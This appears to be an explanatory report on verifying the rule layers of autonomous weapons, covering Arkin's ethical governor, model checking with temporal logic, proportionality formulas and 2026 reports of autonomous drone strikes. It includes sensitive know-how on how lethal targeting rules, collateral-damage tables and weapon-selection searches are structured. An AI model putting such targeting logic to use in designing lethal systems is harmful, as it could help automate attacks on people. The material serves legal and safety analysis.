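# Model Checking Rules of Engagement and Ethical Governors in Autonomous Weapons

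## Weapons that combine learned perception with written rules

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most definitions, including the US Defense Department's, centre on this capacity. The US Navy has used one such weapon, the Phalanx gun, since 1980. It searches for, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. Phalanx and similar weapons have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians around. Machine learning now allows a weapon to identify a truck in a camera image, and so to search for targets on roads and in towns.

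Some designs for these newer weapons use learned software to recognise what is in the scene and a separate set of written rules to determine whether an attack may go ahead. Model checking lets engineers check the written rules by computer in every situation that the rules distinguish. So far they cannot do the same for the learned software, and the rules rely on whatever it outputs.

### One engagement, from camera to weapon

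A small armed drone, for example, might fly over a road with orders to destroy enemy military vehicles and to attack nothing within 200 metres of a hospital. When it finds a vehicle near a hospital, its camera produces an image in the form of a grid of numbers. A classifier, a program trained on many labelled photographs, turns the grid into scores: 0.91 for a military truck, 0.06 for an ambulance and 0.03 for a civilian lorry. The top score exceeds the designers' threshold of 0.85, so the software sends on the statement "target is a military vehicle". Another routine compares the vehicle's position with a stored map and sends on "a hospital is within 200 metres".

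Statements of this kind are percepts. The sensors, the classifier and the routines around them form the perception layer. In this design, that layer passes on the percept without the image or the score of 0.91, and a score of 0.99 would have produced the same percept.

The percepts go to the decision layer, the part of the software that applies explicit rules to decide whether to attack. This layer stores them as beliefs, a technical term for statements it currently treats as true, whether or not they are. The rule permits weapon release only if the target is a military vehicle and no hospital lies within 200 metres. The first condition is met but the second is not, so the drone does not attack.

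Suppose the hospital moved into a school building last week and nobody has updated the map. The road, the truck and the rule are as before, but the decision layer finds no hospital nearby on the map, and the weapon fires. Or suppose the map is right and the vehicle is an ambulance two kilometres further on, but an odd camera angle leads the classifier to score it 0.91 for a military truck. The weapon fires again, although the decision layer has followed its rule in both cases.

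### Why designers keep the layers apart

The arrangement is also common outside weapons. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe it in satellites, rescue robots and unmanned aircraft. A decision-making program sits above a continuous control layer, such as an autopilot, which sits above the hardware. In an aircraft, the program picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. The program rarely works with exact sensor values. Instead, the lower layers alert it when a value crosses a threshold. Each alert has either arrived or not, which keeps the number of situations the program can face small enough to search.

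People can also read a written rule. A military lawyer who sees "no attack within 200 metres of a hospital" can ask why the figure is not 500, and a commander who agrees can have it changed before the next mission. A classifier has no such line to edit, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Changing that behaviour usually means more training, with effects that nobody can fully list in advance. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, makes the same distinction between "symbolic" software, which works with explicit statements and rules, and "sub-symbolic" software such as neural networks, whose decisions are much harder to inspect and therefore to verify.

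Ten yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all in an instant. For a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible versions has more than 24,000 digits. Checking a classifier completely would also require a precise statement of which grids of numbers show an ambulance, and if engineers could write that down, they would have little need to train a classifier. Verification methods for neural networks exist, but they tend to address narrower questions, such as Luckcuck's example of whether a network can give different labels to two images that look identical to a person.

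Written rules also have drawbacks, because people must supply all the statements and rules, and problems that are hard to express in logic are hard to encode. Luckcuck therefore recommends symbolic software for high-level decisions and learned software for tasks such as vision, and adds that a good architecture can stop a failure in a learned component from spreading to the rest of the system. In a weapon, that protection depends on having other evidence. A rule can stop an attack when one percept contradicts another, such as when the classifier reports a truck and a second sensor reports a red cross on the roof. But if the only evidence is a false percept, no contradiction will trigger the rule.

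The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the best-known rule layer for weapons, the ethical governor. It sits between a robot's controller and its actuators and blocks attacks that its rules forbid.

### The law and the orders behind the rules

The rules draw on two sources. One is the laws of war (also called international humanitarian law), which are the treaty and customary rules on how force may be used in armed conflict. Three of their requirements matter most for a decision layer.

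- **Distinction** obliges attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Hospitals and ambulances have special protection on top of this.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions** are steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Among them is a duty, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

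Verification has to come before the proportionality assessment because, as Sari points out, proportionality applies only once the target is a military objective.

The other place is the rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. For example, the law might allow an attack on an army truck 150 metres from a hospital if the expected harm to civilians is small enough, but the imagined drone's orders forbid it even then. Rules of engagement also change from one operation to the next, which is one reason to keep them in a form that people can edit.

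Autonomy makes the duty to verify targets harder to apply. An operator who sends a weapon to hit one particular truck can verify that truck before launch. The drone's operator has chosen only a category, enemy military vehicles, and has never seen the truck that the drone will find. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as still expecting the operator to fulfill the whole duty before launch. Sari argues that this cannot work, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and remains unfulfilled until someone or something has identified that object. If Sari is right, fulfilling this legal duty depends partly on the perception layer.

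### Checking a four-state drone

Model checking automatically explores every possible state of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. A state is a snapshot of everything in the system that matters for the check, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. A property is a precise statement about the system's behaviour. In its simplest form, the drone's decision layer has four states.

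| State | Beliefs | Weapon | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | no target | held | Search, Approach |
| Approach | military vehicle, no hospital near | held | Strike in the clear, Strike near hospital |
| Strike in the clear | military vehicle, no hospital near | released | none |
| Strike near hospital | military vehicle, hospital near | released | none |

The drone starts in Search and moves to Approach when its percepts indicate a military vehicle with no hospital nearby. The vehicle keeps driving during the approach, and the drone receives new percepts. Because of a programming mistake, the program checks the hospital rule only at the start of the approach, so the drone strikes whatever the latest percept indicates, even if a hospital is now nearby.

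The property to check is that the drone never releases its weapon while its decision layer holds the belief that a hospital is near. The model checker begins at Search, follows every transition and tests the property in each state it reaches. The property fails in the last state, and the tool prints the route that led there: Search, Approach, Strike near hospital. This route is a counterexample, a sequence of steps in which the property fails. It shows the programmer that the vehicle drove towards the hospital after the drone had begun its approach.

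The programmer repairs the program by making the drone return to Search whenever a hospital percept arrives during the approach. The drone can no longer reach the fourth state, so the model checker visits the remaining three and reports that the property holds. Anyone could check a program this small on paper, but a realistic decision layer has far too many states for that, and test flights might never include a truck that turns towards a hospital in the last few seconds.

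Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. The operator "always", written □, means that a statement holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written ◇, means that it holds now or at some later moment. Logics for decision-making programs add a belief operator, B, so that B *p* is true when the program holds *p* as a belief. The drone's property becomes:

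□(release → ¬B hospital_near)

The arrow stands for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". An "eventually" property might require that whenever the drone loses its radio link, it eventually flies home: □(link_lost → ◇home). A counterexample to this property must be a run that never ends, such as one in which the drone circles forever waiting for the link to return.

The formula above permits an attack if the decision layer does not believe that a hospital is near. Moving the "not" inside the belief operator gives a stricter version, □(release → B ¬hospital_near), which permits an attack only if the decision layer believes that no hospital is near. If the map has no data for a district and the decision layer has no belief either way, the first version permits the attack and the second blocks it. A model checker can check either version equally well, but it cannot determine which one the law requires.

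Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that nobody can build a precise model of the real world, so they check the program's choices without modelling the road or the hospital, and leave out real-world outcomes. Their model checker explores every combination of percepts arriving or not arriving, so the result holds for any percepts the perception layer could send. This includes false percepts, in the sense that the decision layer will respond to them exactly as its rules prescribe.

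### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Much of the work on checking decision layers uses BDI agents, programs named for their beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe as "probably incomplete, possibly incorrect". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a goal, the beliefs that must be present, and a list of steps. One of the drone's plans might be to line up and release the weapon if the goal is to destroy a vehicle and the beliefs include "military vehicle" and "no hospital near". The program repeatedly takes in percepts and messages, updates its beliefs, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out a step. Because the beliefs and intentions are explicit items in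 the program, a model checker can look them up in every state and check why the program chose an action as well as which action it chose.

### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Weapons that choose their own final targets have reportedly begun to kill people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago, described by the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found the drones in these attacks had no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it selects a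 final target, such as propane tanks, by itself. The evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

International rules are some way off. On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to have experts draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) that the states put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) in The New Indian Express, some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the text uses "elaborate" instead. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding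 rules.

Meduza's account of the Zaporizhzhia drone mentions no rule layer between recognition and attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A rule against attacking near civilians might have saved the three civilians, but only if the perception layer had detected them in time for the drone to turn away.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the analysis of an autonomous system into two parts: whether it makes correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs are. Their work addresses the first. If a search-and-rescue robot misses a survivor under rubble, they are content to say that it made the best decision it could with the information it had. The same defence could be made for a weapon that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, even though it kills the people inside. This raises the question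 of what a proof about the decision layer shows when the percepts may be false.

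## The ethical governor proposed for lethal robots

In 2006 Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the US Army Research Office to fund software that would hold armed robots to the laws of war. The office granted $300,000 over three years, far less than Arkin's earlier defence grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. The main result was the ethical governor, which Arkin and two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, built as a prototype in 2009. Dennis and Fisher write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first implemented system of this kind.

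The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the ethical version as a "bolt-on component". The controller it is attached to does not need to encode any law. In the group's tests, the controller ordered an attack on every enemy target it recognised, so all restraint had to come from the governor.

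### From proposed attack to permission

Arkin's group writes ρ for the action the controller proposes and P for the set of all actions open to the robot. The lethal actions in P that break a rule form the subset P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The governor must stop any action in this subset from reaching the weapons. If ρ is in the subset, the governor replaces it with the null response ∅ (holding fire) or with another action that the rules allow. It then notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for a different approach, and warns the operator.

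Inside the governor, an evidence generator collects the proposed action, the perception layer's output and mission data such as the boundaries of the operation. From these it produces short logical assertions, such as that the target is in a kill zone (an area where the orders allow attacks) or near a medical facility. It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the other components read. These assertions are the only information the governor has about the scene.

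The generator rebuilds the assertions each time the controller submits an action. If the controller keeps resubmitting the attack until the moment of release, this guards against the mistake in the four-state drone, which checked the hospital rule once and then relied on the old result.

A constraint interpreter, implemented in the prototype as a logic program in Lisp, compares the assertions with the rules. If the rules allow force, a collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within a limit. Finally, the lethality permitter either passes the controller's command to the weapons or changes it to one that uses no force.

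### How the governor stores a rule

The prototype keeps each rule as a record with a fixed set of fields. The record for cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
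| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means that the perception layer has identified the target with enough certainty. Another field sorts rules into classes such as proportionality or military necessity, which only affects the order in which the interpreter processes them. The type, the activity flag and the logical form determine whether the robot may fire. When the governor blocks an attack, it can use the descriptions to show the operator which rule was responsible.

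This record's description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The logical form protects more people, and it requires someone to decide what distance counts as near. The interpreter evaluates only the logical form, so a lawyer who approved the description would have approved a different rule from the one the system applies.

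The governor stores its rules in two memories. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and changing them requires permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. These can add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area, and only they can create obligations, which are orders to attack a kind of target. One obligation in the prototype is "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

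### Every prohibition false, at least one obligation true

The algorithm runs only while three conditions hold: a commander has authorised lethal force, the mission has a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility. It then works through the following steps.

1. The governor checks that the perception layer has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The interpreter evaluates every active prohibition. If any of them is true, the robot holds fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot also notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner.
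3. The interpreter evaluates every active obligation. If none is true, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. The collateral damage estimator searches for an acceptable way to strike. If it finds one, the robot attacks.

With *f* for prohibitions and *o* for obligations, steps 2 and 3 come to a single formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

(¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*f*ₘ) ∧ (*o*₁ ∨ *o*₂ ∨ … ∨ *o*ₙ)

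If the rules omit an obligation, the robot passes over a target it should have attacked. But if they omit a prohibition, or its activity flag is left off, the first half of the formula becomes easier to satisfy and there is no warning. The same happens when a prohibition is present but its assertion never reaches the blackboard, for example because the perception layer misses a hospital.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan require an attack to be obligated as well as permissible, because an obligation ties each use of force to a specific order that somebody wrote and accepted. Before a mission, a companion program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator every obligation in plain language. The operator has to accept them one at a time and then type a name to take responsibility for the mission.

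### The certainty measure

In the design, the perception layer labels each candidate target with a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is a number for the certainty of that classification. Before each mission, commanders or their staff set a threshold τ for each class. A target whose λ is below τ is not eligible for attack, but the robot can move closer or use another sensor to raise λ.

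The imagined drone over the road had a score of 0.91 for "military truck" and a fixed threshold of 0.85. Under Arkin's scheme, a commander sending it to a crowded town might set the threshold, τ, at 0.95, and a score of 0.91 would then be too low to permit an attack. Commanders can thus accept more missed targets in return for fewer wrong ones, or the reverse. As in the imagined drone, the system discards the score after the threshold test, and the rules use only the assertion that the robot has discriminated the target.

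Arkin's group also wanted the governor to update λ with intelligence from other units, but said only that the method would likely be probabilistic.

### Searching for a proportionate strike

If an attack passes the prohibitions and obligations, the governor then selects how to carry it out. For this step, the group drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which adds a requirement to the older principle of double effect. Double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer found this too lenient, so he also required the attacker to try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible. The governor implements this requirement by searching over weapons and release positions.

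The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For every release position that would work, it checks the prohibitions again, now against the area the weapon would damage. For the positions that pass, it estimates "carnage", a figure that combines damage to buildings with casualties, and keeps the position with the least. If even the lowest carnage is too high, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot holds fire.

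The group made up figures for each weapon. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

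The civilian radius is always twice the combatant radius, so the estimator counts civilians as being at risk from further away. How much harm is too much depends on the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The limits are hypothetical too:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

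At level 5 the table tolerates every category of collateral damage, so only the prohibitions can still stop an attack.

The legal test of proportionality requires a judgement, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that no known ethical governor could make the necessary inferences. People make the judgement beforehand, when they rate the target and fill in the limits in the table, and the governor only looks up the result. This makes its behaviour predictable, but it does not correct a bad rating, so a commander who rates an ordinary truck at 5 removes the limit for that truck.

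The order of the search also matters, because the search minimises harm for one weapon at a time, starting with the most powerful, and stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. If the GBU-12 would probably kill one bystander and the table tolerates that, the search never checks whether a Hellfire would kill nobody. There may be a good military reason for this, since a Hellfire has only a 20% chance of success in these figures. But Walzer's principle requires as little civilian harm as possible, and this search can accept more.

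### The cemetery and the convoy

The group tested the prototype in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A fixed-wing drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It has authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second contains a hospital and an apartment building.

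In the first test, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: the target is discriminated, is in a kill zone, is a group of soldiers, and is near a cultural landmark. The first and last assertions together make the cultural property prohibition true. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the drone holds fire, and the planning software receives the reason. The governor does not go on to check the obligations or search for a weapon.

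The test re-enacts a real case, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reaches the same result, but because of where the fighters are standing. None of the rules in the test concerns mourners. If the same people had gathered in an open field in the kill zone, the location rule would not have applied, and the result would have depended on whether the perception layer could tell fighters from their families.

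In the second test, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with the hospital a short distance to the west, the apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The interpreter finds that no prohibition applies. The hospital rule forbids making a hospital the object of attack, and the target here is the convoy. The cemetery rule, by contrast, covers anything near the cemetery, so the governor protects fighters near the cemetery more strictly than it protects the area around a hospital.

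The obligation to engage convoys evaluates to true, so the governor begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects some release positions because they would put the hospital inside the area of structural damage, which violates the hospital prohibition. It rejects others because they would damage the crowded apartment building, which is more harm than the target's military necessity justifies. The governor searches until it finds a position that spares both buildings. Every position puts some civilians at risk, and the selected one could kill the people in the taxi. The governor classifies this as limited collateral damage and permits the attack.

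So a governor that works as its designers intended may still kill civilians. The laws of war allow that in some circumstances, and the designers acknowledge that the taxi's occupants may die. Whether the law would allow it here depends on facts assumed in the simulation, including the value of destroying the convoy and the number of people in the taxi.

### What the tests left unchecked

In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin declared all the project's goals complete. The tests showed that a program can turn a scene into assertions, apply legal and mission rules to them, and stop a weapon or change how it is used, as the design specifies. They did not show that it would do so correctly in every situation, because the group ran only selected scenarios. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe the constraints as a proof of concept and leave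 rigorous verification for later, before any deployment.

The 2009 version of the published algorithm has an omission that scenario tests did not reveal. Step 4 optimises proportionality and the next line reads "Engage Target", with no branch for a search that fails. The accompanying explanation says that the governor holds fire in that case, but neither of the two tests reached it. A programmer who followed the algorithm literally would have built a weapon that fires when no acceptable strike exists. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner include the missing branch in their later version.

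A model checker would have found the gap from a one-line property:

□(release → acceptable_strike_found)

The counterexample would be a run in which the target is discriminated, no prohibition is true, an obligation is true, the search over release positions fails and the weapon fires anyway. The rule part of the design would not be difficult to check, because it works with yes-or-no assertions. The search would be harder to check, because positions vary continuously and someone would first have to divide them into a finite number of cases.

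Years later, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) still wrote in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that there had been little direct work on formally verifying ethical principles in practical autonomous systems.

### Overrides and the guilt variable

Any such proof would also need to cover the people who can overrule the governor. In the responsibility advisor, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Two people must separately authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, after reading each rule they are about to break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan generally advise against this second kind of override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out. If it stays in, the robot can violate the property "the weapon never fires while a prohibition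 is true" even when the governor satisfies it.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, acts after a strike. It compares the damage *d* that sensors or ground forces report with the estimate *d̂* made before the attack. If *d* − *d̂* exceeds a set margin, the adaptor raises a variable called guilt. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner stress that the robot feels nothing and that guilt is only a number. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. They stay disabled until people have reviewed what happened.

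The adaptor can therefore respond to a false belief only after the harm is done. In its simulated test, the drone drops a guided bomb believing that no civilians will die, and ground forces then find two dead. The adaptor also assigns less guilt when the mission is more important, so the same two deaths would then restrict the weapon less.

### The assumption about perception

The group's main stated assumption is that robots can achieve accurate target discrimination, with a measure of uncertainty, "despite the fog of war". Arkin, Ulam and Wagner conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote, but they expected machines eventually to do better than people because machines process data faster, can carry more kinds of sensor and can combine reports from many viewpoints.

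Dennis and Fisher point out that the tests rest on the same assumption, because each scenario gives the governor the information it needs up front. For example, the simulator labels the people in the cemetery as enemy fighters. The scenarios therefore test the decision layer and replace the perception layer with correct answers.

The algorithm's assumption that targets can be reliably discriminated matters most where the law requires the most care. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that in asymmetric wars, where fighters may wear no uniform, even people find it very hard to distinguish them from civilians, and that this classification has to come before any coded rule can apply. The algorithm includes it as a single line, "target is sufficiently discriminated", but making that line reliable would require solving much of the problem of distinction.

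### Arkin's claim that robots could outperform soldiers

Arkin's motive was humanitarian. Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* grew out of the hypothesis that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. Arkin does not expect the robots to be perfect, but civilians would be safer if robots made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do.

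Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots might be able to behave more ethically in combat than human soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure and accept its own destruction. It can carry sensors that people lack, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It has no fear or anger. It can avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their misconduct, and its presence might deter some of it.

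Arkin bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 survey of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property needlessly or by hitting or kicking someone. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. If a comrade hurt or killed an innocent noncombatant, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report it.

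These figures are good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but comparing soldiers with robots would also require the rate at which a robot attacks the wrong people under similar conditions, which the project did not measure. Most of the conduct in the survey is deliberate or angry, and a machine without anger may well avoid it. A machine that mistakes a farmer for a fighter makes a different kind of error, which fixed rules about fighters will not correct.

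Arkin's argument is weakest where it treats these errors alike. Arkin lists reasons why soldiers kill civilians, including revenge, profit and the lust for power, and writes that such forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. But the same list includes accidents and collateral damage, which require no malice, and the governor's convoy test ends with a strike that may kill the people in a taxi.

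Arkin admits that "daunting" problems remained, including perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants and ways of ensuring that a robot's behaviour stays within rigorously defined ethical limits. Model checking addresses only the second of these two.

Robots that behave more ethically than soldiers might still not satisfy the public. Arkin's project surveyed military personnel, policymakers, robotics researchers and members of the public, and he reports that 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. More than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample was probably biased in favour of the technology.

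### After the prototype

The Army project ended without a visible decision. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such work and get "little or no feedback". He did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the design.

Arkin and Jaeeun Shim soon adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and can no longer make many of the expressions that carers rely on. According to Dennis and Fisher, this version monitors conversations between patient and carer for signs of tension, such as raised voices, and then speaks or gestures to ease the situation. It still separates gathering evidence from applying rules, but its rules select actions, whereas the military governor mostly blocks them. More recently, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposed a governor for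 robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with symbolic rules.

Military interest has continued in other forms. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose legal instruments that software evaluates each time an AI agent acts. They count autonomous weapons as agents and a military mission plan as one such instrument, so somebody would again have to write orders as conditions that a computer can evaluate.

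## Writing the laws of war and mission orders as checkable rules

Before a model checker can check a rule, somebody has to write it in a form that a computer can evaluate. If the written version differs from the law or order it came from, as it did in the ethical governor's record for cultural property, a proof will cover the wrong rule. This risk is small for a rule about places and much larger for a rule that calls for judgement.

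### A zone limit and a limit on harm

Suppose the imagined drone's orders forbid it to attack outside a marked zone. In temporal logic, the rule might read:

□(release → B target_in_zone)

The drone may release its weapon only if the decision layer believes that the target is inside the zone. The rule's author must still decide what has to be inside the zone, and when. A bomb that hits a truck ten metres inside the boundary will throw fragments across the boundary, and a moving truck may leave the zone between release and impact. The author might therefore require the whole damage area to be inside the zone at the predicted moment of impact. The rule is then a calculation with coordinates, so two lawyers who apply it to the same case will get the same answer, and a commander can check it against a map.

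The proportionality rule, with its ban on excessive civilian harm, fits the same template:

□(release → B harm_not_excessive)

A model checker can prove this property as easily as the first. But the formula only refers to a belief about whether harm is excessive, and some person or program must still decide when that belief holds. Whether a target is in a zone can be worked out with geometry, but there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether harm is excessive.

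Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, give examples of the difficulty. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, and a simple formula can express that. But commanders might not agree on whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command were meeting in one of these buildings, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack. The law allows for this because its standard is the judgement of a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances. A commander has to explain what advantage and harm they expected but doesn't have to assign a weight to each officer or civilian, whereas a program needs such weights to make the same comparison.

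### The targeting cycle, one module per test

Zurek and colleagues start from the targeting cycle, the series of steps that NATO commanders follow before they use force. They reduce it to six stages and work out which legal tests belong to each.

| Stage | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | The commander reviews the aims of the operation | None |
| 2. Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets and estimate advantage and harm | Distinction; choice of the least harmful among similar targets |
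| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and ways of delivering them | Proportionality; minimising harm; exclusion of illegal weapons |
| 4. Capability assignment | The commander matches a weapon to the target | Earlier tests again, in more detail |
| 5. Execution | The unit carries out the attack | Earlier tests again, until release |
| 6. Assessment | Staff record the effects and look into any violations | None, but the record must show why the attack went ahead |

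In the model, a separate module performs each test, with fixed inputs and outputs. The modules work on "decisions", each of which combines a target, a weapon, its ammunition and a method of delivery. One module lists the available decisions. Another predicts the possible results of each and their probabilities, and a third scores every result for military advantage and for the wellbeing of civilians. The expected score of a decision is the average over its results, weighted by probability:

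expected score = Σ p(r) · v(r)

Here p(r) is the probability of result r, and v(r) is its score. The legal modules then compare these expected scores.

Zurek and colleagues call the modules that supply the scores the cognitive part of the system, and the legal tests the reasoning part. They want the reasoning part to use explicit rules, because stage 6 requires that people can reconstruct why an attack took place. The cognitive part may use machine learning. They suggest computing the scores with either a formula based on data about the weapon and the people nearby, or a program trained on examples that people have scored by hand. With the trained program, a proof about the legal tests would take as given a learned estimate of how bad each outcome is.

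They also assume a working module for distinction, and admit that building one would take sophisticated recognition software. They expect such software to be feasible for some tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, well before it can recognise that a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

### Three formulas for choosing an attack

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, gives the three main tests in their most readable form. MA is the military advantage expected from an attack, and IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians.

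The first test comes from Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol. When a commander can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one that endangers civilians least:

if MA<sub>x</sub> ≈ MA<sub>y</sub> and IH<sub>x</sub> < IH<sub>y</sub>, select target x

Proportionality sets an upper limit on harm for each unit of advantage. The limit is a number, p:

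an attack is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p

Several attacks may pass this test, but the law also requires the attacker to reduce civilian harm as far as feasible. The third formula therefore selects the attack with the lowest IH / MA.

The 2023 model adds two filters. One removes attacks that use weapons forbidden by treaty, and the other removes attacks that would achieve less than the commander's stated minimum. An attack has to pass all five filters. If more than one attack passes, the system ranks them by military advantage, and if none passes, there is no attack.

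The ratio p does the same job as the ethical governor's table of tolerated harm.

### What depends on the ratio

Suppose an enemy command truck is parked beside a market. Staff score military advantage from 0 to 10 and measure harm in expected civilian deaths. If a small missile has a 60% chance of killing no civilians and a 40% chance of killing three, its expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 deaths. These figures are invented.

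| Attack | Expected advantage | Expected civilian deaths | IH / MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 9 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Small missile now | 6 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Small missile after the market closes | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

If p is 0.5, all three attacks count as proportionate. At 0.25 the bomb no longer does, and at 0.1 only the evening attack does. In each case, the rule on minimising harm selects the evening attack.

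Now suppose the truck will leave before evening. The best remaining option is to fire the missile now, and p alone determines whether that is lawful. The drone fires if p is 0.25 and holds fire if p is 0.15. Whoever sets p at 0.25 has decided that four points of advantage are worth one expected civilian death. The treaty doesn't give a value for p, and neither do Zurek and colleagues.

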